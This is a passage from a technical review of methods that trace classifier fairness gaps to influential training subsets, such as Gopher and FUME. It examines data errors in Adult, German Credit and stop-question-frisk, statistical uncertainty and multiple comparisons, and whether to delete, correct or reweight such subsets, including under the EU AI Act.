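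ACS Income, which covers only people who worked, also uses each person's own income, and a larger share of men than of women is above the threshold there too. Joint tax returns therefore don't fully explain women's lower recorded incomes, and calling joint-return records the major source of the bias is an overstatement. Joint incomes may still explain why deleting all the married people from Adult nearly closes the gap.

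A developer could test this because the original survey contains both adjusted gross income and total personal income. She could replace Adult's label with personal income for the same people, retrain, and delete the married people again. If the deletion still removed most of the gap, joint incomes would not be the explanation.

### German Credit: who is in the pattern?

For German Credit, Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the top patterns may contain errors, because the older people in them mostly have good credit labels. But older borrowers may have paid their instalments on time more often. The known faults in this dataset are in its attributes and sampling, not its labels.

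The statistician Ulrike Grömping published a corrected version, called South German Credit, in 2019. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) names it, Adult and COMPAS as the de facto benchmarks for fair classification, while acknowledging that all three have problems. Grömping found that the dataset's widely used code table, which explains what each coded value means, was wrong in several places. These corrections affect the leading patterns:

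| Meaning in the old code table | Corrected meaning |
|---|---|
| Female, divorced, separated or married | Women who are not single, and single men |
| Male, married or widowed | Single women |
| Checking account below 0 DM | No checking account |
| No checking account | Checking account with at least 200 DM, or salary paid in for at least a year |

The old table's code for women applies to 310 of the 1,000 people, and the data don't show which of them are women. If Gopher used the old table, its top pattern, "women aged 45 or over", is a mixture of older single men and older women who were not single, and its pattern of older men with a good credit history may include single women. If FUME also used the old table, its top pattern would describe people without a checking account, not people with an overdrawn one, and another of its top five, "no checking account, no known property", would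 describe people whose accounts were in good order.

The measured reductions in the gap still hold, because deleting the same rows has the same effect whatever their codes mean. But the explanation is wrong, so a developer who looked for discrimination against older women, or for a problem with overdrawn accounts, would be investigating the wrong people.

The sample is also skewed. According to its documentation, South German Credit is a stratified sample in which bad loans are heavily overrepresented. Thirty per cent of its loans are bad, and 74.2% of older people and 64.0% of younger people have good labels, a gap of 10.2 points. If only 5% of the bank's loans were bad and it sampled good loans without regard to age, restoring the missing good loans would multiply the odds of a good label by about 8 in both groups. The rates would then be 95.9% and 93.5%, a gap of about 2.4 points. A sampling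 rule that does not depend on age can therefore make the age gap in the labels about four times as large.

### Stop-question-frisk: false records or unequal treatment?

The stop-question-frisk data raise a different problem, because the label describes a decision by the police. Pradhan and colleagues note that the data helped show that the police had acted unconstitutionally, and they see the top patterns as examples of unequal treatment. This interpretation requires the labels to be accurate. If officers had not frisked the people they said they frisked, the data would be poor evidence of unequal treatment.

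An accurate label can still be unsuitable, depending on the classifier's purpose. If the classifier is meant to predict what officers will do, "frisked" is the right label for everyone an officer frisked. If it is meant to identify people whom officers have good reason to frisk, some of those labels are wrong. Blum and Stangl give a similar example of labelling bias, in which a system learns to rate job applicants from a biased manager's past scores, which accurately record what the manager decided but not how good the applicants were.

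The attributes are less certain than the labels. The officer who judges whether someone "fits a relevant description" or is "casing" a victim also has to justify the stop. If officers describe the same behaviour as casing more readily when the person is Black, then the white and Black people recorded as casing did not behave alike. The claim that officers discriminated by not frisking white people who seemed to be casing a victim depends on "casing" meaning the same thing for both groups.

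The data also contain only people officers stopped. If officers stopped white people only for very suspicious behaviour but Black people on slight grounds, the white people in the data would have given officers more reason to frisk them. Even equal frisk rates would then conceal unequal treatment, so the recorded gap would understate it.

### What evidence would tell the four apart?

Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that Gopher needs help from error-detection tools or outside information about where the data came from. Each of the four possibilities calls for different evidence:

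| Possibility | What to check | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Experts relabel random rows from inside and outside the subset | More errors inside, in a direction that widens the gap |
| Badly measured attribute | The field's definition and code table, and the same fact in a second source | The entry means something different from its name, or differs in meaning between groups |
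| Skewed sample | The selection rules, and counts from the population or the full archive | Some kinds of people are missing or over-represented |
| Accurate records of unequal outcomes or treatment | All of the above | Labels, attributes and counts agree with the other sources |

Experts who relabel the subset also need to relabel a comparison sample from outside it, because many datasets contain errors throughout. If 10% of the labels are wrong both inside and outside the subset, wrong labels may not explain why removing it reduces the disparity. The experts should not see the recorded label or, where possible, the person's group, so that they don't repeat the original bias.

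The lender could use bank statements to tell apart the two datasets with identical numbers. If someone had entered repayments as defaults, the statements would show that 30 of the 60 recorded defaults among protected homeowners were false. If the group really repaid less often, the statements would confirm all 60. But if records of repaid loans were missing, statements for the borrowers on file would not reveal the gap, because every remaining label would be correct. The lender would need the bank's full list of loans, which would show that 60 protected borrowers are absent from the training data.

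No document can settle a judgement such as whether someone was casing a victim. Video of the stop would let reviewers compare the officer's description with what the person did, but it would show nothing about the people the officer chose not to stop. To check for that kind of selection, the developer would need observations of who was on the street and how they behaved.

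## Could a small influential subset be an accident of the sample?

A subset can get a large responsibility score by chance. Wrong labels, poor measurements, skewed samples and real differences between groups can each explain a subset's influence, but only if that influence is real. The original gap is only an estimate from a limited number of held-out people, and the search compares thousands of subsets and reports the best. If the developer uses the same held-out people to choose a subset and to measure its effect, the luck that helped the subset rank first also inflates the reported effect.

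### How uncertain is the gap?

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that researchers usually report fairness measures as single numbers, although they are noisy estimates from finite samples. For statistical parity, let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the rates of favourable predictions among $n_1$ privileged and $n_0$ protected people in the held-out data. The standard error of the gap is

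$$\sqrt{\frac{r_1(1-r_1)}{n_1}+\frac{r_0(1-r_0)}{n_0}}$$

Suppose a developer holds out 200 people from German Credit, 118 older and 82 younger, and the classifier gives favourable predictions to 74% of the older and 64% of the younger applicants. The 10-point gap has a standard error of about 6.7 points and a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 23 points. Among all applicants, the classifier might favour older people by twice the measured gap, or slightly favour younger people.

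Measures that use only some of the held-out people, such as equal opportunity and predictive parity, are noisier still. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports that when classifiers were trained on smaller samples to predict people's occupations, their gender gaps on the test data varied more. For surgeons, the gap in true positive rates had the same direction in most samples but was reversed in some. With the smallest samples, the classifiers identified only 41 surgeons in the test set. The statistical parity gap varied least, with a variance of about 0.01, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 for the other two measures.

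### Comparing the same people before and after

The change in the gap is less noisy than the gap itself, because the developer measures it on the same people:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta-\Delta_{-S}) = \mathrm{Var}(\Delta)+\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_{-S})-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta,\Delta_{-S})$$

Suppose the classifier retrained after the deletion approves six more younger applicants and two fewer older ones, so the gap falls by 9 points. If the developer had measured the two gaps on different sets of 200 people, the covariance would be zero and the standard error of the change would be 9.3 points. When both gaps are measured on the same 200 people, the standard error is only 3.1 points, because the 192 people whose decisions stay the same contribute nothing to the change.

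The developer now has a fairly good idea of how much the gap changed, but still doesn't know how large it was before the removal. A 9-point reduction closes less than half of the gap if the true gap among all applicants is 20 points, but reverses it if the true gap is 4 points. Responsibility divides the change by the original gap, so a published figure of 90% is compatible with both cases.

### Thousands of candidates, one set of people

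Surve and Pradhan report that FUME explored 2,299 subsets of German Credit across its four levels. Suppose that none of these subsets has a real effect, but that retraining without any one of them changes eight borderline decisions, four in each age group. If each change is equally likely to narrow or widen the gap, there is a 1 in 256 chance that all eight narrow it, closing 8.3 of the 10 points. On average, about nine of the 2,299 subsets would do this by chance.

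Many of the subsets overlap, which doesn't change the average but tends to group the lucky ones into clusters of similar patterns. A developer could mistake such a cluster for confirmation. Eight changed decisions is also a realistic number. FUME's best subset closed about 9.8 points of the gap, and eight more approvals among the 82 younger people in the test set would be enough to do that.

Researchers who audit a classifier for many subgroups at once have the same problem. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) treats such audits as hypothesis tests, as Cherian and Candès did earlier. Gopher and FUME include no comparable test, although Gopher considered up to 62,955 candidates.

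In both systems' experiments, the published reductions in disparity were almost certainly measured on the same test data used to choose the subsets. Pradhan and colleagues define a subset's responsibility on the test data and describe no other held-out set. Surve and Pradhan also define a subset's attribution on the test data and rank subsets by it. Retraining removes the errors in Gopher's influence estimates, but the measured reduction could still partly reflect which people happened to be in the test data.

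### Small subsets can matter when every record is correct

Removing a small part of the data may erase a gap even when the gap is beyond doubt and the removed data contain no errors. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) asked how far a statistical result can move if someone deletes the most influential small fraction of the data. In one of their examples, a Mexican microcredit trial with about 16,500 households, the estimated effect on business profits was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Deleting one household changed the estimate to +0.4. Deleting 15 changed it to +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant result in the opposite direction.

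They explain this with a ratio of signal to noise. Let $\Delta$ be the change needed to overturn the result, which for a fairness gap is the size of the gap. Let $\sigma$ be the noise, the number that a standard error divides by $\sqrt{N}$ for a sample of $N$ rows. To first order, deleting a fraction $\alpha$ of the data can overturn the result if

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} \le T_\alpha$$

where $T_\alpha$ depends mainly on $\alpha$ and on how the rows' influences are distributed. For $\alpha = 1\%$ and normally distributed influences, it is about 0.027. A conventional test instead calls a result significant if $\Delta/\sigma$ exceeds $1.96/\sqrt{N}$. That threshold shrinks as the sample grows, but $T_\alpha$ does not. With more than about 5,400 rows, a result can therefore be statistically significant and still depend on 1% of the data. Broderick and colleagues found such sensitivity even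 in simulated data that fitted their model perfectly and contained no abnormal points.

A larger version of the one-parameter loan model shows the same effect. Suppose a lender has 20,000 correctly recorded loans, of which 10,500 fit the rule that older borrowers repay and younger ones default, and 9,500 contradict it. The gap in predicted repayment probability is 5 points, with a standard error of 0.7, so it is clearly not zero. Deleting any 1,000 of the fitting loans leaves 9,500 on each side and closes the gap. Those 1,000 loans are 5% of the data, so they have a responsibility of 1 and an interestingness of 20, the highest possible for their size. Yet they are no different from the other 9,500 fitting loans. Removing the loans that match a pattern will usually reduce the gap less, because some of them contradict the rule.

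Some results that Broderick and colleagues examined were less fragile and still held after 5% or even 10% of the data was removed. They don't recommend discarding a fragile result, but they would be more careful about applying it to a somewhat different population. Konrad and Kuschnig cite formal tests for whether a set's influence is excessive.

### How much do gaps vary between training runs?

A classifier's gap also depends on which rows happened to be in the training data and, for some models, on random choices during training. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this by training a model on each of 101 resamples of the training data, and repeated this for ten splits into training and test data. For a logistic regression on the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white people averaged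 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8.

They also calculated how often two of the models agree about the same person. If $B_0$ of $B$ models predict one class and $B_1$ predict the other, this self-consistency is

$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

It equals 1 if all models agree and is about 0.5 if they are evenly split. For random forests on COMPAS, nearly a quarter of the test cases had values close to 0.5. Deleting almost any part of the training data could change the predictions for these people, so they plausibly account for the borderline decisions in the FUME example.

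Cooper and colleagues conclude that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair once one accounts for this variation, but their conclusion mainly concerns error rates. In their results for New York mortgage applications, a logistic regression made positive predictions for 84.8% of white and 73.3% of non-white applicants, a difference of 11.5 points with a standard deviation of only 0.2. So a statistical parity gap, the main measure in the Gopher and FUME experiments, can be large and stable even when the gaps in error rates are small. Adult is one of two benchmarks where the error rates also differed reliably.

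German Credit is much less certain. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* reports results from 1,000 splits with 1,001 random forests each. The averages indicated equal error rates across groups, but the estimates still varied a lot even with about a million forests. This gives little reason to trust a result from one forest on one split, though it doesn't rule out a gap in approval rates between age groups.

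More recent studies differ on how much the random seed matters. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training runs of a speech model that differ only in their seed. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, results varied 2.7 times as widely between runs as the confidence interval from a single run would suggest. The paper treats the difference between the two most extreme runs as descriptive, not as a statistical test, because the researchers picked that pair after seeing the results. The same caution applies to a training subset picked because removing it reduced the disparity most.

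*Fairness Theatre* (2026) found almost no variation across 20 random seeds in an early warning system tested on about 42,000 people. The largest change was half a percentage point in a false positive rate, in a group of 778 people. Such stability is plausible if training involves few random choices, as with logistic regression, which has a single best fit. A random forest, by contrast, depends on its seed by design.

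Fairness measures can also depend on how the data is prepared. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) compared different ways of preparing a banking dataset and found especially large variation in these measures. Comparisons based on statistical parity were more stable than those based on equalized odds, but still varied.

### Do the safeguards in Gopher and FUME rule out chance?

Gopher and FUME exclude very small subsets, which protects against accidents like the single Mexican household. But this minimum support applies to training rows and doesn't make the test set any larger. It may even add noise, since deleting more rows can change more borderline predictions. On German Credit, Surve and Pradhan found subsets that removed a large share of the gap in all three size ranges they tried: below 5%, from 5% to 15%, and above 30%. When subsets of every size can nearly erase a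 gap, the gap is probably fragile.

A second defence is that the subsets are coherent, as one would expect of systematic data problems. Restricting the search to patterns excludes most possible subsets, but thousands of patterns remain, and one that reduces the disparity by chance is as easy to interpret as any other. It would help to know how often an arbitrary pattern reduces the disparity as much as the top-ranked ones do. Surve and Pradhan's test of unlearning, which used 1,000 random and 1,000 coherent subsets, is close to the experiment needed, but they don't report where FUME's top subsets would rank among them.

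Both research teams also say that their results agree with earlier findings about the datasets. This agreement is reasonable evidence for Adult, where the role of marital status was known beforehand. It is weaker evidence for German Credit, where Gopher's top pattern seemed to make sense even though the faulty code table probably mislabels the people in it. People who find a misread pattern convincing may also be convinced by one that arose by chance. In a fairer test, experts would try to pick out the likely causes from a mix of the top patterns and random ones of the same size, without knowing which are which.

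### Guided removal against random removal

A study from September 2026 shows how to check a result of this kind. Snel and Schulz (2026), in *Attributing Cohen's d*, worked with models that predict a person's age from brain images or blood measurements. The models learn from people without a diagnosis of the disease in question. If a model then predicts too high an age for a patient, doctors can read the excess as a sign of disease. Cohen's $d$ measures how well this separates patients from healthy people:

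$$d = \frac{\bar{g}_{\text{patients}} - \bar{g}_{\text{healthy}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{g}$ is a group's average excess in predicted age, corrected for the model's general age bias, and $s$ is the pooled within-group standard deviation. Like a fairness gap, $d$ compares two groups in held-out data, but for $d$ a larger difference is better. Snel and Schulz suspected that people with undiagnosed disease in the training data made the models less sensitive.

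They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and similar age, then split the pairs into a selection half and an evaluation half. They used the selection half only to score the 40,000 training subjects by influence on $d$, and the evaluation half only to report results. Removing high-scoring subjects automatically raises $d$ on the selection half, so the difference in $d$ between the selection and evaluation halves measures overfitting.

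They then removed the highest-scoring 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of subjects and retrained the model. For comparison, they removed the same number at random, keeping everything else the same. They repeated all of this with ten seeds. These are the average values of $d$ on the evaluation half when they removed 10%:

| Disease | Patients in evaluation half | Before removal | Guided removal | Random removal |
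|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | 84 | 0.671 | 0.871 | 0.665 |
| Cerebrovascular disease | 404 | 0.333 | 0.384 | 0.333 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 1,000 | 0.601 | 1.439 | 0.603 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 1,000 | 0.359 | 0.919 | 0.358 |

Guided removal beat random removal for every disease, seed and amount removed. Random removal had almost no effect even at 50% removal, so the gains did not come from having less training data. The difference between guided and random removal within each seed also varied far less than the raw values. For multiple sclerosis, $d$ varied by ±0.15 between seeds, but the difference varied by only ±0.03.

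However, the data contain only 168 patients with multiple sclerosis, and each seed splits the same people differently, so the ten seeds are not independent studies. The small spread shows that the result doesn't depend on one lucky split, but it doesn't show what would happen with new patients.

Snel and Schulz also found that a simpler target works better when the selection half is small. With 84 or 404 patients, selecting subjects by their influence on the plain difference in averages worked better than selecting by influence on $d$, because the estimate of $s$ was too noisy. With 1,000 patients, $d$ worked better. For the same reason, a developer with few held-out people might search for subsets using the gap in predicted probabilities, which is less noisy than the gap in yes-or-no decisions.

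Ruling out chance did not explain why removal helped. For diabetes, the flagged subjects had higher blood sugar than similar unflagged ones, which fits the suspicion that they had undiagnosed disease. For kidney disease, the clearest difference was in ethnicity, and Snel and Schulz can't tell whether this reflects a medical signal or a fairness problem.

### Applying the design to patterns

A developer could adapt this procedure to Gopher or FUME as follows:

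1. Split the held-out people into a selection half and an evaluation half. Run the whole search on the selection half, including any choice of support range or pattern length, and then fix the list of patterns.
2. Train the original model with at least ten seeds, and retrain it without each listed subset using the same seeds.
3. Do the same after deleting random rows, and after deleting randomly chosen patterns of about the same support.
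4. On the evaluation half, report the original gap with its confidence interval and the change in the gap in percentage points.

Comparing a chosen pattern only with random rows is too easy a test, because deleting random rows barely changes the make-up of the training data. Deleting the rows that match almost any pattern does change it, so the chosen pattern also needs to be compared with random patterns. If deleting a listed pattern reduces the disparity more than deleting any of 99 random ones, luck would produce that result about once in 100 attempts. With five patterns on the list, the chance that at least one does so by luck is up to 5%.

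German Credit is too small for this check to be conclusive. With half of the 200 held-out people, the gap would have a standard error of 9.4 points. Reducing that error to 2 points would take about 2,200 held-out people, more than twice the whole dataset. On Adult, with half of a 20% held-out set, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, and the gap is roughly 20 points. A fresh evaluation there could show whether deleting men with a bachelor's degree from the training data removes half of the gap.

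## Should a responsible subset be deleted, corrected or reweighted?

Even if a fresh evaluation confirmed that deleting the men with a bachelor's degree from the Adult dataset halves the gap, the developer would still have to decide what to do with their records. A removal test compares the original model with one that excludes the subset in order to explain the original's bias, and this doesn't justify deploying the second model. Surve and Pradhan present FUME as a way to show a data scientist which groups to inspect, and they treat finding the errors in those groups as the next step.

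The right repair depends on the cause. Recall the lender who approves a group's homeowners if more than half of its past homeowners repaid:

| Records of protected homeowners | Smallest deletion that leads to approval | Repair that fits the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 20 repaid, 30 defaulted, 40 repayments missing | 11 correct records | Find the missing files, or count each recorded repayment three times |
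| 30 repaid, 60 defaulted, 30 of the defaults false | 31 records, at least one of them correct | Correct the labels (16 corrections are enough for approval) |
| 30 repaid, 60 defaulted, all correct | 31 correct records | None, because the records have no fault |

Deletion works in every row of the table, but it never restores the true records.

### Changing the rows

A faulty row may be wrong in only one or two attributes, so Gopher can also search for a change to a subset instead of deleting it. It applies the same change, such as adding eight hours to the working week, to every row that matches a pattern. Pradhan and colleagues call the result an update-based explanation.

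Let $v$ be the common change, with one entry per attribute. Gopher estimates the new model with its one-step gradient method. The change in the parameters depends only on how $v$ alters the subset's gradients:

$$\theta_v - \theta^* \approx -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\big[\nabla\ell(z_i+v,\theta^*)-\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta^*)\big]$$

Multiplying this by the gradient of the gap, $\nabla\Delta(\theta^*)$, gives the estimated change in the gap. Only the first term in the brackets depends on $v$, so the largest reduction comes from

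$$v^* = \arg\max_v\; \nabla\Delta(\theta^*)^{\top}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell(z_i+v,\theta^*)$$

Pradhan and colleagues print this objective with the opposite sign, which would select the change that widens the gap most. Their results suggest that the software uses the correct sign.

Gopher solves the problem by projected gradient descent. It adjusts $v$ in small steps in the direction that improves the objective. If a step produces an invalid value, such as a marital status between "single" and "married", Gopher replaces it with the nearest valid one.

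In the one-parameter model of the 20 past loans, such changes reduce the gap more than deletion does. Deleting one of the 13 loans that fit the model's age rule lowers the 30-point gap by 3.7 points. Changing that borrower's recorded age instead makes the loan contradict the rule, so 12 loans fit and eight don't, and the gap falls by 10 points. Closing the gap completely takes three false ages or six deletions.

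In Gopher's experiments, updates usually did less than deletion:

| Dataset | Rows | Change | Gap reduction, deletion | Gap reduction, update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Women aged 45 or over | To men under 45 | 55.2% | 42.0% |
| German Credit | Men aged 45 or over, all credits duly repaid | To men under 45 with a weaker credit history | 35.8% | 21.6% |
| Adult | Divorced, separated or widowed people aged 45 or over | To married | 13.3% | 13.8% |
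| Adult | Never-married women | Sex and marital status | 19.1% | 0.6% |
| Adult | Wives with a bachelor's degree | Education | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| SQF | White people who seemed to be casing a victim | To not casing a victim | 8.2% | 13.7% |

Deletion also did better for the other three published patterns. Updates therefore did better in only three of the nine cases, and on Adult by half a percentage point or less. The German Credit results are surprising because changing a recorded age had more effect than deletion in the loan example. Perhaps also changing the women's recorded sex let the model link their good credit labels to being male instead of young.

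These changes correct the data only if the original entries were wrong. Otherwise, a model trained on the changed data would learn from records that don't describe real people. The people recorded as older women in German Credit were not younger men, though some may not have been women, because the code table was faulty. The officers who recorded white people as casing a victim may have judged them correctly.

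An update gives a more specific diagnosis than a deletion because it points to the attributes on which the gap depends. For the white people in SQF, changing the record of casing reduced the gap more than deleting the rows did. This gives a developer a reason to check how officers used that entry, but it isn't evidence of an error. In the loan example, every record was correct, and changing three ages to false values still closed the gap.

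The method also can't correct labels, because $v$ changes only attributes. If a clerk entered repayments as defaults, Gopher would search for a change to the borrowers' ages or housing that compensates for the wrong labels. A real correction takes each value from a better source and may differ from row to row. In Adult, for example, it would replace a couple's joint income with each person's own. The developer should make these corrections even if the gap widens, because the old values were wrong.

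### Giving rows less weight

Reweighting leaves the records as they are and changes how much each one counts in training. Deletion is the extreme case, in which a record's weight drops from the usual 1 to 0.

IFFair, the reweighting method from Yang and colleagues, estimates how removing a training row $z$ would change each group's total loss. For group $a$, the estimate is

$$I_a(z)=\sum_{j:\,G_j=a}\nabla\ell(z_j,\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)$$

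The difference $D(z)=I_0(z)-I_1(z)$ is negative if removing the row would help the protected group more than the privileged one.

IFFair-Uniform, one of the method's two variants, selects rows whose removal would help the protected group and harm the privileged one, and gives them all the same weight between 0 and 1. It chooses the weight that minimises several fairness gaps together without lowering the model's performance by more than a set amount. This variant would be easy to apply to a pattern, since all matching rows could share one weight.

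IFFair-Diverse gives each row with a negative $D$ its own weight, $1-d_i$, by solving

$$\min \sum_i d_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i d_i D_i \le \lambda_f \sum_i D_i,\qquad 0\le d_i\le 1$$

A second constraint of the same kind protects the model's overall performance. The setting $\lambda_f$ is the share of the possible fairness improvement that the weights must achieve.

This variant mostly deletes whole rows, although Yang and colleagues describe it as fine-grained. If three rows have $D$ values of −4, −3 and −1 and $\lambda_f$ is 0.75, the weighted sum must reach −6. Without the second constraint, the optimal solution removes the first row and two thirds of the second, and keeps the third. In general, if a linear problem with two such constraints has a solution, it has an optimal one in which at most two rows get a weight strictly between 0 and 1. With $\lambda_f = 1$, the method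 must delete every row with a negative $D$.

In tests with a neural network, IFFair-Diverse cut the statistical parity gap from 13.5 to 4.0 points on German Credit, and accuracy rose from 76% to 79%. On Adult, the gap fell only from 19.3 to 17.3 points, with almost no change in accuracy. A simpler method, which sets weights according to how common each combination of group and label is, widened the German Credit gap to 25.3 points. Yang and colleagues compared IFFair with other ways of preparing data but didn't test deletion, so their results don't show that partial weights work better than deletion.

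Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* that deletion treats borderline rows like the most harmful ones and ignores what a row contributes to accuracy. For a linear model trained on Adult, they removed each training row in turn and measured the effects on fairness and held-out loss. The two effects were almost unrelated (rank correlation −0.11), so a row that widens the gap between groups may still help the model predict well.

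Their method changes the weight of every row, including those that narrow the gap. Let $I_i$ be the estimated change in the gap if row $i$ were deleted, $U_i$ the corresponding change in held-out loss, and $\epsilon_i$ the change in the row's weight. The weights solve

$$\min_{\epsilon}\; -\sum_i \epsilon_i I_i+\lambda\sum_i\epsilon_i^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\epsilon_i I_i\le\Delta,\quad \sum_i\epsilon_i U_i\ge 0$$

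The first term is the estimated change in the gap, and the second keeps the weights close to 1. The constraints prevent the gap from reversing and the estimated loss from rising. If only the first constraint takes effect, the solution is

$$\epsilon_i=\frac{\Delta\, I_i}{\sum_j I_j^2}$$

In the loan example, the formula gives each of the 13 fitting loans a weight of 10/13, or 0.77, and each of the seven contradicting loans a weight of 10/7, or 1.43. Both sets now have a total weight of 10, so retraining with these weights closes the 30-point gap exactly. Reweighting also avoids the arbitrary choice of which six loans to delete.

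The performance constraint can fail in the same example. If 65% of the held-out loans also fit the rule, the original model already has the lowest possible held-out loss. A small change in any row's weight then has no first-order effect on the loss, so every $U_i$ is zero and the constraint allows any reweighting. But the reweighted model predicts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone, which raises the average loss by about 7%.

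Qiao and colleagues tested soft and hard versions of several unlearning methods on tables, photos and online comments. The soft versions had smaller fairness gaps in every setting and generally lost less accuracy. With hard removal, fairness stopped improving once 5% to 20% of the rows were gone, while accuracy kept falling. The researchers updated trained models for a limited number of steps or with an influence formula, so their results don't show whether soft weights would beat deleting a subset and retraining from scratch.

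Weights based on influence also lack a reason for counting a row less, which known sampling rates provide. In the lender's case with missing files, counting each remaining repayment three times restores the true proportions. For German Credit, the bank's actual share of bad loans would similarly justify reweighting.

### What deletion costs

The most visible drawback of deletion is lower accuracy, although the loss was at most about 4% for FUME's top subsets. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal, 2025) reports similarly small losses for image classifiers. One of its models learned to detect smiles from photos that included about 60,000 smiling women and 10,000 smiling men. The best of several unlearning methods improved that model's statistical parity between the sexes by 97.37%.

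Overall accuracy can fall only slightly even when accuracy for a small group falls a lot. Deleting all women from the stop-question-frisk data lowered the forest's accuracy by 1.78%, but women make up only 6.51% of the training data. If their share of the test data is similar and the loss is in percentage points, accuracy among women could have fallen by up to 27 points without any change among men. Surve and Pradhan don't report accuracy by sex. The retrained forest's predictions for women would also be based entirely on data about men, so using it on women would be hard to defend.

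Deletion also changes decisions about individuals. In the first loan example, one deletion led to five more approvals and no new refusals, while another closed the gap because the retrained model refused everybody. Surve and Pradhan acknowledge that such changes may violate individual fairness, the principle that similar people should be treated similarly, but they leave this problem to future work. A developer who has retrained the model already has the predictions from before and after the deletion, and can count how many people gain and how many lose.

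People outside the two groups being compared can lose as well. Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, studied what happens when a classifier "forgets" one group. They used three versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to sort celebrity photos into young women, young men, old women and old men. They then suppressed the category "young woman" in three ways:

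- Prompt erasure removes the category's text representation.
- Prompt reweighting removes it too, but first mixes it into the other three categories.
- The refusal vector removes the direction that separates young women from everyone else in the representations of the images and the text.

The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, ranged as follows across the three versions of CLIP:

| Method | Young women | Young men | Old women | Old men |
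|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt erasure | −97 to −99 | about +1 | +61 to +71 | about 0 |
| Prompt reweighting | −97 to −99 | −14 to −26 | +60 to +70 | +20 to +29 |
| Refusal vector | −26 to −34 | −28 to −39 | 0 to +16 | −34 to −41 |

Haruna and colleagues describe the large shift towards old women as bias moving from one group to another. They say this happens because young women are closer to old women than to young men in CLIP's representation. Both prompt methods also widened the parity gap, which the study defines as the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracy.

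But accuracy for old women rose sharply, because the classifier could no longer mislabel them as young women. In the smallest model, it rose from about 26% to 97%. The gap widened because the prompt methods reduced accuracy for young women to zero by design. The clearest harm to other groups is the drop in accuracy for young men under prompt reweighting and for all men under the refusal vector.

The study also did not delete training data or retrain a model, so it is only an analogy for Gopher and FUME. The analogy still suggests a risk, because a model retrained without one group's rows bases its predictions for that group on whichever remaining people resemble it. The published results for Gopher and FUME cover only one sensitive attribute per dataset. Someone who deletes older women from German Credit to reduce the age gap should therefore also measure the gap between women and men, and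 the results for each combination of age and sex.

### Adding data or training a separate model

If records are missing, the best repair is to find them. The lender in the first row of the table could reach approval by deleting 11 defaults or by recovering 11 of the 40 missing repayments. Recovery takes more work, but it improves the lender's knowledge of the group instead of reducing it. Pradhan and colleagues note that adding suitable rows can also reduce bias, but they leave the hard problem of finding such rows to future work. Choosing new rows because they shrink the gap would have the same weakness as choosing deletions that way, so it is safer to collect records for everyone who belongs in the sample. If the records already describe the group accurately, more data of the same kind won't close the gap.

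A different problem arises when an attribute means different things in different groups. Chang and colleagues tried a separate model for a subgroup of mainly Native American and African American men for whom prior offences counted unusually heavily. The subgroup's false positive rate fell by 7.5% and its accuracy rose by 7%. Removing the number of prior offences from the original model reduced the disparity moderately but made its predictions noticeably worse.

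The separate model looks like the better choice, but the original disparity was small. The subgroup's accuracy was only about 1% lower than the population's, and its false positive rate was about 1% higher. If all these figures are percentage points, the separate model more than reversed the disparity. It was also trained on only about 9% of the training data, which would be fewer than 100 people in a dataset the size of German Credit. The developer also has to use each person's race and sex to choose which model to apply, which the law may forbid in areas such as lending.

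### The legal duty to examine training data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. High-risk systems include most of those that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose.

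These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, because a 2026 amendment postponed them by 16 months. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the data governance duties are otherwise unchanged and that the deadline for other high-risk systems is August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mainly provided more time.

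Article 10's standards for data can help in choosing between repairs, although it doesn't prescribe removal tests or any particular repair. Correcting false labels and recovering missing files bring the data closer to those standards. Deleting every woman's record makes the data less representative, and giving older borrowers a false age introduces errors, even if either change closes the gap.
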